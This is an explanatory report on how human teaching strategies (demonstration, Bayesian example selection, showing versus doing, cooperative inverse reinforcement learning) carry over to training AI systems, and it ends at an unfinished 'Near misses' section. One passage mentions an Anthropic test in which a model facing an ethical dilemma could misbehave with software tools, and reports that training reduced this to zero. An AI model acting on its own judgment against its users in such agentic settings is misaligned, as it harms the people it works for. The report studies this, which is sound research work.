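# Human teaching strategies and what carries over to training AI systems

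## What teachers do and how machines are trained

Teaching is behaviour that one individual carries out so that another will learn. Much of it happens outside schools, as when a parent shows a child how to hold a spoon or a cook tells a new colleague that the sauce needs another minute. Engineers who train AI systems have a related problem: they want a machine to behave in ways that they can recognise, and often produce themselves, but cannot write down as a program. They have therefore borrowed or reinvented most of what human teachers do. Machines now learn from demonstrations, comparisons, praise and written comments, although some of these methods resemble human lessons without keeping what made those lessons effective.

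Researchers disagree about what counts as teaching, and *The cultural evolution of teaching* (Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023) sets out two definitions. For biologists, a knowledgeable individual teaches when it changes its behaviour in front of a naive one, gains no immediate benefit, and so helps the naive one learn more easily. Meerkats and some ants teach by this definition. Many psychologists instead require an intention to help someone learn, so a lesson counts as teaching even if nobody learns from it. The psychologists' definition suits machine training better, because engineers intend a machine to learn something, and the instructive cases are often those where it learned something other than what they intended.

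A teacher has several ways to teach someone to make tea for the first time. She can make a cup while he watches, or use water that has not boiled so that he sees how pale the tea is. She can show him two cups and say which is better. When he tries it himself, she can praise him, or tell him that he is halfway done and the leaves now have to steep. She can also explain that cooler water extracts less flavour from the leaves. Each method gives him different information. In the demonstration he sees a whole sequence of actions but not the reasons for them. From the comparison he learns which cup is better. When she praises him, he knows he did something right but has to guess what. When she says he is halfway done, he knows how far along he is but not how well he is doing. He can apply the explanation most widely, even to teapots and kitchens he has never seen, provided that he understands the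 words.

Explaining is also less common across cultures than people who went to school tend to assume. Brandl and colleagues cite an experiment in which caregivers taught their child a game. American caregivers led, guiding and praising the child, while caregivers in Vanuatu divided the task with the child and expected them to learn by watching and joining in. Among the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, adults talk to children under four for less than a minute per hour of daylight.

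### How a learner knows that a lesson is meant

A demonstration of tea-making uses one kettle, in one kitchen, on one afternoon. The learner has to work out which parts apply to tea-making in general, and ordinarily that would take many examples. In *Natural pedagogy*, a 2009 psychology paper, Csibra and Gergely argue that human communication lets people learn from fewer. If someone shows you once how to open a milk carton, you learn how to open that kind of carton, because she has signalled that the demonstration is for you and you trust her to have picked something worth knowing. Psychologists call signals of an intention to communicate "ostensive". They include eye contact and the special intonation that adults use with infants. The theory of natural pedagogy holds that human infants come prepared to notice these signals, to expect that the adult is about to refer to something, and to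 take what follows as knowledge about a whole kind of object.

Some of the best evidence concerns what children choose to copy. Toddlers who watch an adult make a toy mouse hop across a table into a house will often just put the mouse in the house. If the adult first tells them that the mouse lives there, they copy the hopping more often. Csibra and Gergely reason that the child already knows where the mouse lives, and so takes the hopping to be the new information the adult wants to convey. *Social cognition* recounts another experiment, in which infants learned to turn on a light by touching a box with their head when the demonstrator had first made eye contact. Without the eye contact, hardly any did.

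Adults also respond to being addressed. In *The effect of ostensive communication on immediate and delayed memory*, Galusca, Papeo and Bonatti (2025) showed 37 adults videos of an actress performing meaningless movements with unfamiliar objects. Viewers who saw her look into the camera later reproduced about 38% of the pairings of movement and object, compared with 23% for viewers who never saw her look up. The benefit disappeared when the objects were familiar. When the actions were familiar too, eye contact was associated with worse recall, and the researchers suggest this is because it is odd for someone to look you in the eye and show you how to use an everyday object such as a key.

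The theory's larger claims have held up less well. One was that young infants follow an adult's gaze only after an ostensive signal. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, found that six-month-olds also follow it when the adult first looks down and shivers, which catches the attention but communicates nothing. Another prominent finding was that being addressed makes nine-month-olds remember an object's appearance at the expense of its location. Thiele, Kalinke and colleagues (2023), in *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants’ Object Encoding*, list one partial and one failed replication. In their own experiment, eye contact made infants look longer when the object had been replaced with a different one, but not when it had only moved. The same pattern appeared when the infants merely watched two adults make eye contact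 with each other, so the signal need not be directed at the learner. Michel and Thiele (2025), in their review *Revisiting the Object-Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues*, report that eye contact helps infants remember objects at some ages and not at others. Brandl and colleagues accept that humans inherit an unusual receptiveness to information from other people, but they doubt that any of it is specific to being taught, and point out that many species that do not teach also attend to eye contact.

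So the case for a specialised instinct is weak. Still, people often learn something different from a demonstration when they believe it is meant to teach them, and this more modest claim is the one that matters for machines.

### How machines learn

A machine learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. For a kitchen robot, the situation is what the camera records and the action is an arm movement. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word. Training changes the policy, and training methods differ in what counts as a sign of improvement.

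Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across a very large amount of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model to make the word the writer actually used more likely. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, regard this as a very inefficient form of imitation. GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 billion words and word pieces, while an average twelve-year-old has encountered about 100 million. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same procedure to a far smaller set of example responses that show how an assistant should answer.

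Other methods work with numbers instead of examples. A reward function gives a number to situations or actions, say a high one for a good cup of tea and a low one for a cold cup. In reinforcement learning (RL), the learner tries actions and shifts towards those that earned more reward. Somebody has to supply the reward function, but nobody knows how to write one down for most things that people care about. One way round this is to ask people which of two responses they prefer, train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. Practitioners call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it in a wider family of methods, some of which train directly on the comparisons without a reward model.

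Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and works out which reward function that person is pursuing. If the tea-maker always empties the kettle and refills it, a reward for fresh water would explain this, and a learner that pursued fresh water could still act sensibly with a different make of kettle.

A teacher can give a machine the same correction in several of these forms. Hillier and colleagues imagine a learner who writes that 18 + 17 = 25. The teacher can mark the sum as wrong, supply the answer 35, or point out that the learner forgot to carry the ten. A mark is easy to turn into a reward, and a right answer is easy to turn into an example for supervised fine-tuning. The remark about carrying contains the most information, because it applies to every other sum that requires carrying, but it is the hardest to turn into a training signal.

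### Why a copy drifts

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning. A teacher performs the task many times, a recording pairs each situation with the action she took, and the learner trains to predict the action from the situation. This needs no reward function and no trial and error. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is a form of behaviour cloning in which the actions are words.

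Imitation can fail because the learner's own actions determine which situations it meets next. A competent tea-maker never lets the kettle boil dry, so her recordings don't show what to do when that happens. A machine trained to copy her may make one small mistake that leaves it with a dry kettle, and without an example to follow, it is likely to make another.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the task has T steps, each wrong step costs at most 1, and the copy chooses wrongly with probability ε in situations of the kind the teacher visited. In the worst case one wrong action leaves the copy lost for good. A slip at the first step then costs T, a slip at the second T − 1, and so on. Weighting each by ε and adding them up gives roughly εT²/2. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound,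 which two of them had proved earlier:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is a policy's expected total cost over the task, π is the copy and π* is the teacher. With an error rate of 1%, the copy's expected cost can exceed the teacher's by up to 1 on a ten-step task and up to 4 on a twenty-step task. On some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the task's length, so no proof could remove the T² for copying in general.

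Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations. Then it attempts the task itself, and for each situation it gets into, the teacher states what she would have done there. Those answers join the original demonstrations, the learner trains again on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. By the second or third round the data include the dry kettle and the instruction to refill it. The guarantee becomes

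J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where ε now measures errors in the situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. (The full theorem adds a small constant and requires enough rounds, a number that grows roughly with u times T.) If the teacher could put things right within a few steps, u stays small and the damage grows only in proportion to T. Spilled water is a mistake of that sort. Salt in the pot is not, and where a mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. In tests on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

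For years researchers thought the T² was unavoidable when a learner copied without further help from the teacher. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it came from counting errors step by step. They analysed a learner that minimises the logarithmic loss, which is larger the less probable the learner thought the teacher's action was. Added up over a demonstration, that loss measures how improbable the learner finds the demonstration as a whole. If the same policy governs every step, and the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, the chance that the copy ever leaves the teacher's path depends on the number of demonstrations and the range of policies it might have learned, not on the length of the task. Leaving the path can do damage of at most T, so the expected damage grows with T rather than T². On a simulated walking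 robot and an Atari game, the gap between copy and teacher, adjusted for length, did not grow as the task got longer.

This is encouraging for language models, which are trained with this loss, but it does not fully solve the problem. The proof assumes that the learner can represent the teacher's policy and that the teacher never varies, whereas human teachers vary all the time. Foster and colleagues prove that the quadratic growth can return when the teacher varies, unless mistakes are recoverable in a sense close to that of Ross and colleagues. They also accept that labelling the learner's own attempts probably helps in practice, for reasons that existing theory does not explain well.

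### What counts as transfer

Under DAgger, the learner gets more from the same teacher, but she has to do more. She must be available while the learner makes mistakes, and say what she would do in situations she would never have got into herself. Foster and colleagues point out that this is expensive or impossible in many applications. Any strategy borrowed from human teaching should likewise be assessed on whether the machine's learning rule uses the information the teacher provides, how much human effort the strategy takes, and whether the learner behaves well in situations unlike those it was taught on.

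A training method can do well by one measure and badly by another. Hillier and colleagues report a robotics result in which 70,000 human demonstrations produced a better policy than 240,000 recordings of software agents, so the expensive human data were worth collecting. They also describe a navigation experiment in which a learner performed well while it had an expert to follow and failed once the expert was gone. It had learned to follow the expert instead of learning the route, but the difference didn't show while the expert was present. By contrast, training did carry over to a new situation when the AI company Anthropic trained its model Claude on a small set of conversations in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. Misbehaviour then fell to zero in a quite different test, where the model itself faced the dilemma and could act on it with software tools.

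The easiest of these questions to overlook is whether a learning rule uses what the teacher put in, because human learners interpret a lesson without being asked to. Someone learning to make tea knows that he is being taught, what cups are for, and that people dislike burning their mouths. He also looks for the purpose of each movement, so if the teacher scratches her nose while the kettle boils, he doesn't copy that. Hillier and colleagues use the psychologist Michael Tomasello's distinction between emulation, which reproduces someone's actions and their results, and true imitation, which also models the intention behind them. Behaviour cloning has no step that takes intention into account, so the same recordings would produce the same policy whether the person in them was teaching or just making tea to drink.

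Large language models have narrowed part of this gap, because they have learned a great deal about both kettles and lessons. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares shaping the model to raising a child, but acknowledges having "much greater influence" than a parent. It also tells the model that its character emerged through training, and gives reasons for what it asks. A model can therefore have information about its own teaching that no earlier machine learner had. In supervised fine-tuning, however, each update still pushes the model towards the words of the example, regardless of what the model could infer about why someone chose them. If the teacher's intention has any effect, it is on how the model generalises from those words.

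## Showing a task instead of just doing it

A cook making chicken handles the raw meat, washes her hands and continues cooking. If she is teaching a beginner who is watching, she may wash them with extra care so that he notices that raw chicken should not touch other food. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to distinguish doing a task from showing it.

Behaviour cloning does not model what a demonstrator intends. But people often act differently when they mean to teach a task than when they are just doing it, and a machine may be able to use the difference. Psychologists can now predict much of this difference. It is less clear whether a machine should assume that the person it watches is teaching, and the best evidence from human teachers is against assuming so.

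### Examples that rule out wrong answers

The theory began with simpler lessons, in which the teacher only picks examples. Suppose you want to teach "even number" to someone who has never met the idea, and you may give three examples. The numbers 2, 2, 2 are all even, and so are 2, 18, 202. If you drew from a finite list of even numbers at random, putting each one back, the two sets would be equally likely to come up. Yet a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that "even number" means the number 2, as Ho and colleagues point out. The other set rules that out, along with most other wrong answers. ("Numbers ending in 2 or 8" survives, so a teacher could do better still.)

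Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turned this intuition into a model, an approach known as Bayesian teaching. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability and, after seeing some examples, shifts towards the hypotheses under which those examples were likely. How likely they were depends on how somebody picked them. A speaker teaching the word "cat" might point at a random object, which turns out to be a desk, and say that it isn't one. Or she might point at a random cat. The random cat tells the learner more than the desk does, but in neither case is she trying to be helpful. A teacher who is trying follows a different rule, and a learner who knows this can draw a stronger conclusion:

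P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here d is a set of examples, h is a hypothesis, P(h) is how plausible the learner found it beforehand, and ∝ means "in proportion to". In the teacher's line, she favours examples that would make the learner believe the right hypothesis, and the exponent α sets how strongly. When α is 0, she picks at random among true examples, and as α grows, she settles on the best ones. In the learner's line, he believes a hypothesis to the extent that a helpful teacher would have picked these examples for it.

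Each line depends on the other, which looks circular. One way to solve it is to start with a learner who thinks the examples are random, work out the best teacher for that learner, then the best learner for that teacher, and repeat until nothing changes. Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's choices end up close to the result of this calculation, not that people do it in their heads.

They tested the claim with a game. A teacher sees a rectangle on a board and clicks on points, and the computer marks each point as inside or outside. A learner who sees only the marked points has to draw the rectangle. The model predicts that a teacher with two inside points will put them in opposite corners and will put outside points just beyond the edge. Eighteen students played the teacher. After an adjustment for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners and 97% of their outside points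 were in the band closest to the rectangle. Students who were told that a teacher had picked the points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners. Students who had picked the points themselves showed no such tendency.

*Pedagogical learning* (2017) extends the idea from rectangles to a more practical case: regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. People taught a pattern by giving strings that did and did not match it, and their helpful examples came in clusters. Learning algorithms commonly treat examples as independent draws in no particular order, so they discard this structure. As a proof of concept, the researchers added reasoning about the teacher to an existing algorithm.

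### Doing, observing and showing

A demonstration is also an example, but it consists of a whole series of actions, and the hypothesis behind it is a reward function. Ho and colleagues describe it with three equations. The equation for doing is

P_doing(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. Q(s, a) is the total reward, according to the reward function R, that she can expect if she takes action a in situation s and does her best from then on. She usually takes the best action but sometimes slips, and λ sets how often: near 0 she is almost perfect, and at large values she acts at random. To get the probability of a whole demonstration, one multiplies the probabilities of its steps.

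The equation for observing is inverse reinforcement learning in its Bayesian form:

P_observing(R | j) = P_doing(j | R) P(R) / Σ P_doing(j | R′) P(R′)

The observer sees a demonstration j and asks, for each reward function R′ that he considers possible, how likely someone pursuing it would have been to act like this. The equation for showing then turns the observer's inference into the demonstrator's goal:

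P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α

The demonstrator compares all the demonstrations she could give and favours those from which an observer would infer the right reward function. She imagines an observer who thinks she is only doing the task. The reasoning stops after one round, whereas in Shafto and colleagues' model, teacher and learner adjust to each other until they agree.

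*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A person walks to her destination either over the grass or along the pavement, and both routes are equally good. A learner knows that the pavement is always fine and has to work out whether the grass is too. Before watching her, it gives even odds that the grass is fine.

When she is only doing the task, she takes each route half the time if the grass is fine, and always takes the pavement if the grass is off limits. An observer who sees her on the grass therefore knows that it is fine. If he starts from even odds and sees her on the pavement, he weighs ½ × ½ = ¼ for "fine" against ½ × 1 = ½ for "off limits", which gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is fine.

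Now suppose the grass is fine and she wants to show it. If she were merely doing the task, she would have no reason to prefer the grass to the pavement. But walking on the grass would raise the observer's belief in the truth to 1, while taking the pavement would leave it at 1/3. With α = 1, she picks the routes in proportion to those numbers, so she takes the grass three times in four. With α = 2, the weights become 1 and 1/9, and she takes it nine times in ten. As α grows further, the probability that she takes the grass approaches 1.

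### How people behave when they show

Ho and colleagues tested whether people act as the showing equation predicts in two experiments, each with 60 participants recruited from an online job site. In the first, which excluded one person for missing data, participants moved around a grid with three possible goals and knew which one held the reward. Some earned a bonus for reaching it. Others earned a bonus based on the performance of a partner who would see their moves but did not know where the reward was.

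The model predicts that the route matters when someone is showing a task, because some routes reveal the goal sooner, even though anyone who sees the last step knows the goal. For example, a person can reach a goal up and to the right by going right and then up, but the first half of that route looks like a trip to another goal in the lower right corner. Going up first avoids the confusion. Over three trials with each of two goals, people who were showing the task took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing it.

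For the remaining goal, the model predicted no difference, but people who were showing the task swerved more on the way. They changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for people who were just doing it. Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved to signal that they were heading straight for the goal. That may be right, but an observer who relied on the model's equations could not have interpreted the swerves that way. This kind of mismatch becomes important later in the report.

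The second experiment had 58 usable participants and used a grid of coloured squares. Reaching the yellow square earned ten points and ended the round, and white squares didn't affect the score. Orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or dangerous, so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants lost two points each time they stepped on a dangerous square. They all knew which colours were safe. Half also knew that another person would watch their moves and then have to cross a different grid, and that the observer's points would count towards the participant's bonus.

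People who were doing the task took a short safe route to the yellow square. People who were showing it wandered through the safe colours, stayed on coloured squares when white ones were available, and stepped back and forth between squares. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. The extra steps didn't help them reach the yellow square, but they were excellent evidence that those colours were safe, because nobody would linger on a square that loses them points. The two groups still earned similar totals.

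Ho and colleagues then gave the human demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which looks for the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable. It recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing. The algorithm has no model of teaching and treats every demonstrator as just doing the task, so the improvement came entirely from the people. The task was very small, with three unknown colours, but the result is useful because an engineer could get the improvement by changing the demonstrators' instructions without changing the code.

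In a follow-up, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) replayed all 464 demonstrations from the coloured grid to new people, who had to say which colours were safe. The researchers told some of them that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them the colours. This separated the benefit of a better demonstration from the benefit of knowing that it was meant to teach. Most of the benefit came from the demonstration itself. Demonstrations made to teach raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.5, while being told that the demonstration was a lesson raised them by a factor of 1.14, an effect that was only just statistically significant.

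The follow-up also improved the model of the demonstrator. In the newer version she plans one step at a time, and each step earns her

r + κ × (b_after − b_before)

where r is the ordinary reward, b is the observer's belief in the true reward function before and after the step, and κ is how much she cares about teaching. This lets her trade points against clarity, and it accounts for the stepping back and forth, since each extra crossing can persuade the observer a little more.

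### Should a machine assume that it is a pupil?

If people change their behaviour in order to teach, then an algorithm that assumes they are simply doing the task has a false model of them. Correcting the model seems natural, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the theoretical case for it. The paper begins with two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. First, a robot that adopts the reward function of someone who wants coffee would end up wanting coffee itself, when it should want her to have some. Second, making a cup efficiently while the robot watches is a poor way to teach it. A person would do better to show it where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot has been on the heat too long, and to let it try for itself even if the first results are undrinkable.

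Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The human teaches and the robot learns, though the rules require neither, because both get less reward if the robot misunderstands what she wants.

One of the paper's examples shows why an expert performance can be a bad lesson. A person makes two items, in any mixture of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, which is between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.52. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects people to act this way learns only that θ is above one half. If it considered all values equally likely beforehand, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes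 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1.00. An expert would do that only if θ were exactly one half, so the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The robot's items are then worth 3.2 more, which outweighs the 0.04 she lost on her own.

So far, this is an argument for teaching a literal learner, one that assumes people are only doing the task. Her next choice shows why the learner should be pedagogic, assuming that people are teaching. By the same calculation, she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The literal learner infers that θ is exactly 0.5, which is usually wrong, whereas a learner that expected teaching would understand her correctly. The error does no harm in an office where the robot has only three options, but it could in a longer task.

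*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes such a task in a simulated kitchen. The human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A literal learner doesn't infer from this that she wants soup. A pedagogic learner (Fisac and colleagues call it "pragmatic", after the way a listener interprets what a speaker leaves unsaid) reasons that if she wanted salad, and wanted the robot to know it, she would have added the spinach by now, so it switches to soup.

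With four possible recipes, the human and robot cooked the right one 97% of the time when the human taught and the robot expected her to. Under standard inverse reinforcement learning, where the human ignored what the robot might infer, the rate was 46%. These figures assume a human who makes some mistakes. With a perfectly rational human the rates were 100% and 71%, and with a very erratic one they were 29% and 24%. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve these games, which made larger problems solvable. In those problems, the human again taught, and the robot again did better by treating her actions as teaching.

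But every human in these kitchens was simulated and programmed to behave exactly as the robot expected. Fisac and colleagues describe how the human's and robot's expectations could differ. Suppose the human can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The red button could mean the red object or the blue one, and either convention works if both sides follow it. People tend to settle on red for red, but a robot that has solved the equations may have settled on red for blue.

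### Why a literal learner is safer

Return to the person who may walk on the grass, but suppose now that she isn't teaching anyone. Half the time she happens to take the pavement. The literal learner then puts the probability that the grass is fine at 1/3, which is too low but leaves the matter open. A pedagogic learner that expects her to be as informative as possible reasons that she would have walked on the grass if she could, and puts it at 0. From there it cannot recover, because in Bayes' rule a hypothesis with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever happens next. (A pedagogic learner that expects the looser kind of teaching, with α = 1, arrives at 1/5.)

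The opposite mistake does less damage because the learner learns too little but nothing false. If she takes the pavement to teach that the grass is off limits, the literal learner again stops at 1/3 when it could have gone to 0.

Milli and Dragan proved that something like this holds in every game in which human and robot share the same payoff. Let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the robot that responds best to her. Let H₁ be the pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and let R₁ be the robot that responds best to H₁. If U is the payoff of a pair, then

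U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes three lines:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ is at least as good a partner for R₀ as H₀ is.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

So if a robot takes a teacher literally, the pair do at least as well as a literal human with a literal robot. If the robot mistakes a literal human for a teacher, the pair do no better than that and may do worse. This holds even if the human isn't rational, as long as her attempt to teach doesn't make the pair do worse.

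The theorem ranks the human-robot pairings but doesn't show how far apart they are, so it doesn't settle which robot to build. The pedagogic robot gains G = U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀) with a pedagogic human and loses L = U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁) with a literal one. If a fraction p of people teach, the pedagogic robot is the better choice when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. That could easily be the case where nearly everybody teaches and mistakes do little harm.

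Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations that people had made on the coloured grid to a literal and a pedagogic learner, which had to guess the true reward function from eight options. The pedagogic learner used the newer model of showing, with settings that Ho and colleagues had chosen to resemble the human demonstrations. As the theorem predicts, a pedagogic learner watching people who were just doing the task did significantly worse than a literal learner watching people who were teaching. When people were teaching, the literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic learner therefore showed no advantage even in the situation it was designed for.

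This only appears to contradict the first line of the proof. R₁ is the best response to the model of a teacher, and people differ from that model. When Milli and Dragan generated the demonstrations from the model instead, the pedagogic learner did better, as expected.

Part of the gap comes from differences between people. Milli and Dragan checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model better fitted each participant. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who were just doing the task. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach, and the rest behaved more like people just doing the task. In a simulation with that mixture of teachers, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

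In another, finer mixture, a simulated person switches between the two models from one step to the next. When everyone followed the pedagogic model half the time, which was the best single figure for the group, the pedagogic learner was right 97% of the time. When each person had a separate figure, to reflect differences between participants, it was right only 90% of the time.

But variation doesn't explain everything. A drop of about ten points would still have left the pedagogic learner ahead of the literal one, and with real people it wasn't ahead. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that these affect the literal learner less. The unexpected swerving in the earlier experiment may be one such departure. A pedagogic learner treats every detail of a demonstration as deliberate, so it is sensitive to details that its model gets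 wrong.

Giving the learner a more accurate model of people may not help. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic learner the half-and-half mixture, which predicted human behaviour far better than either pure model, but the learner did no better. They show how this can happen with a small example of nine observations of people who pursue either goal A or goal B. Those pursuing A did x twice and y once, and those pursuing B did y twice and z four times. A model that matches these frequencies exactly has people do y a third of the time under both goals. A learner with even prior odds who sees y therefore gives each goal a probability of one half, and its chance of being right all three times that y occurred is (1/2)³, or 0.125. Another model wrongly has people with goal B do y two thirds of the time. It predicts behaviour less well, but a learner that uses it gives B a probability of two thirds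 on seeing y, which raises its chance of being right all three times to 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.148. The less accurate model gives better results here because its error offsets another one: the learner began with even odds although B was twice as common. Anyone who improves one part of a learner's model of people can unknowingly remove an error that was offsetting another.

People run the same risk when they assume that somebody is teaching them. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, gave 85 preschoolers a toy with four hidden functions. An experimenter told some of them that she would show them how the toy worked, then pulled a tube to make it squeak. Left to play, these children found an average of 0.72 functions out of the other three. Children who saw her make it squeak apparently by accident found 1.2, and children who saw no demonstration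 found 1.15. Like the pedagogic learner with the grass, the children she taught seem to have reasoned that if the toy did anything else, she would have shown them.

But the children did not always reason this way. In another group, the experimenter gave the same lesson and then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. These children found 1.3 of the other functions on average, as if they understood that she might have had more to show. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching someone teach an adult, who would presumably have needed a different lesson. The pedagogic learners in the robot studies apply one assumption to everything they see, regardless of whether a lesson is complete or whom it is meant for.

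Human adults in the 2018 study by Ho and colleagues coped well too. Telling observers that they were watching a lesson helped them slightly, and the researchers found no sign that the benefit depended on whether the demonstrator had really been teaching. A mild assumption of helpfulness seems to do little harm when the observer has common sense about people. Problems arise when a machine combines a strong assumption with a narrow model. Milli and Dragan suggest instead putting the effort into building simpler robots that people find easier to teach.

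### When the teacher is a machine too

Much of the case against the pedagogic learner depends on people being unpredictable. Designers can make an artificial teacher as consistent as they like, and several groups have paired such teachers with artificial learners.

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) used two simulated robot arms and three blocks, with 35 goals such as stacks and pyramids. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the teacher wants to demonstrate "blue next to green". If it moves blue across, blue may end up next to red as well, and the learner can't tell which placement was intended. Moving green over to blue makes the goal clear. To encourage such choices, the researchers gave the teacher extra reward in training whenever it could infer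 its own goal from its own movements. In situations chosen to be ambiguous, 9% of this teacher's demonstrations were still ambiguous, compared with 64% of an ordinary teacher's.

Some learners also received the same kind of extra reward. The overall score is the rate at which the learner identified the goal multiplied by the rate at which it could reach a goal. With 100 demonstrations per goal, an ordinary teacher and learner scored 0.15. Training only the teacher this way raised the score to 0.31, training only the learner raised it to 0.52, and training both raised it to 0.62. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the ordinary pair scored 0.70 and the specially trained pair 0.82, so clear demonstrations matter most when there are few of them.

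The learner's share of this success is not an answer to Milli and Dragan, although Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also call their learner "pragmatic". Their learner has no model of the teacher and doesn't assume that the teacher is choosing informative actions. It has practised making its own goals recognisable, and it interprets the teacher's actions according to what it would have been doing if it had acted the same way. The teacher also told it whether each guess was right, so wrong guesses did not last.

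Teachers can also be informative while doing a task normally, by choosing which situations to demonstrate. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) describes a teaching algorithm for a simulated car that demonstrates only expert driving but chooses where each demonstration starts. It uses the learner's current policy to pick the demonstration that should bring the learner's estimate of the reward function closest to the right one, much as a driving instructor takes a pupil who can't park to a parking space. In the simulator, the learner, which used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, learned much faster this way than from demonstrations picked at random. A version of the teacher with only a rough estimate of the learner's policy, and no information about how the learner updated it, did nearly as well as one with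 full information. This may be the easiest lesson for engineers with human demonstrators to borrow, since the demonstrators can do the task as they normally would.

Language models are now plausible teachers too. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a task from research on human teaching. A learner travels down a network of points, collecting rewards, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the one path the learner took, and may reveal a single connection. If the learner passed up a richer route, a good teacher infers that the learner probably didn't know about some connection on it. A lazier teacher reveals whichever connection joins the largest rewards.

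Human teachers had split into two groups, one that reasoned about what the learner knew and one that followed the rewards. Most of the language models scored near the best possible, and the Bayesian model of an ideal teacher described their choices better than any shortcut did. Some, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, had more mixed results. Harootonian and colleagues warn that a model might have learned a sophisticated shortcut that produces the same choices without representing what the learner knows. One result suggests that the models resemble human teachers only to a limited extent. Human teachers improved when the experimenters first had them mark three connections that the learner probably lacked, and the improvement lasted. The language models also marked sensible connections, but then taught no better, and sometimes worse.

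These results apply only partly to demonstrations, because choosing one fact to reveal differs from performing a task. But they bear on the pedagogic learner's main weakness, its assumption that the demonstrator is teaching. If most language models teach in much the same way, that assumption would be wrong less often for them than for people, three in ten of whom did not seem to teach even when an experimenter asked them to. The learner would still need a correct model of how its particular teacher chooses, but developers could test that model in advance by running the teacher as often as they liked. They can't do this with the people who demonstrate tasks to a household robot. For that case, a literal learner remains the safer design, along with clear instructions telling demonstrators that the robot will learn from what they do.

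## Mistakes and bad behaviour as teaching examples

Someone teaching a learner to make tea could make a cup with water that hasn't boiled, to show him how pale it is. This can teach him more than another good cup if he knows it is a mistake and can work out what went wrong. People often convey both with a word or a grimace. AI training can easily lose either piece of information, and the system then learns to imitate the bad example.

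### Near misses

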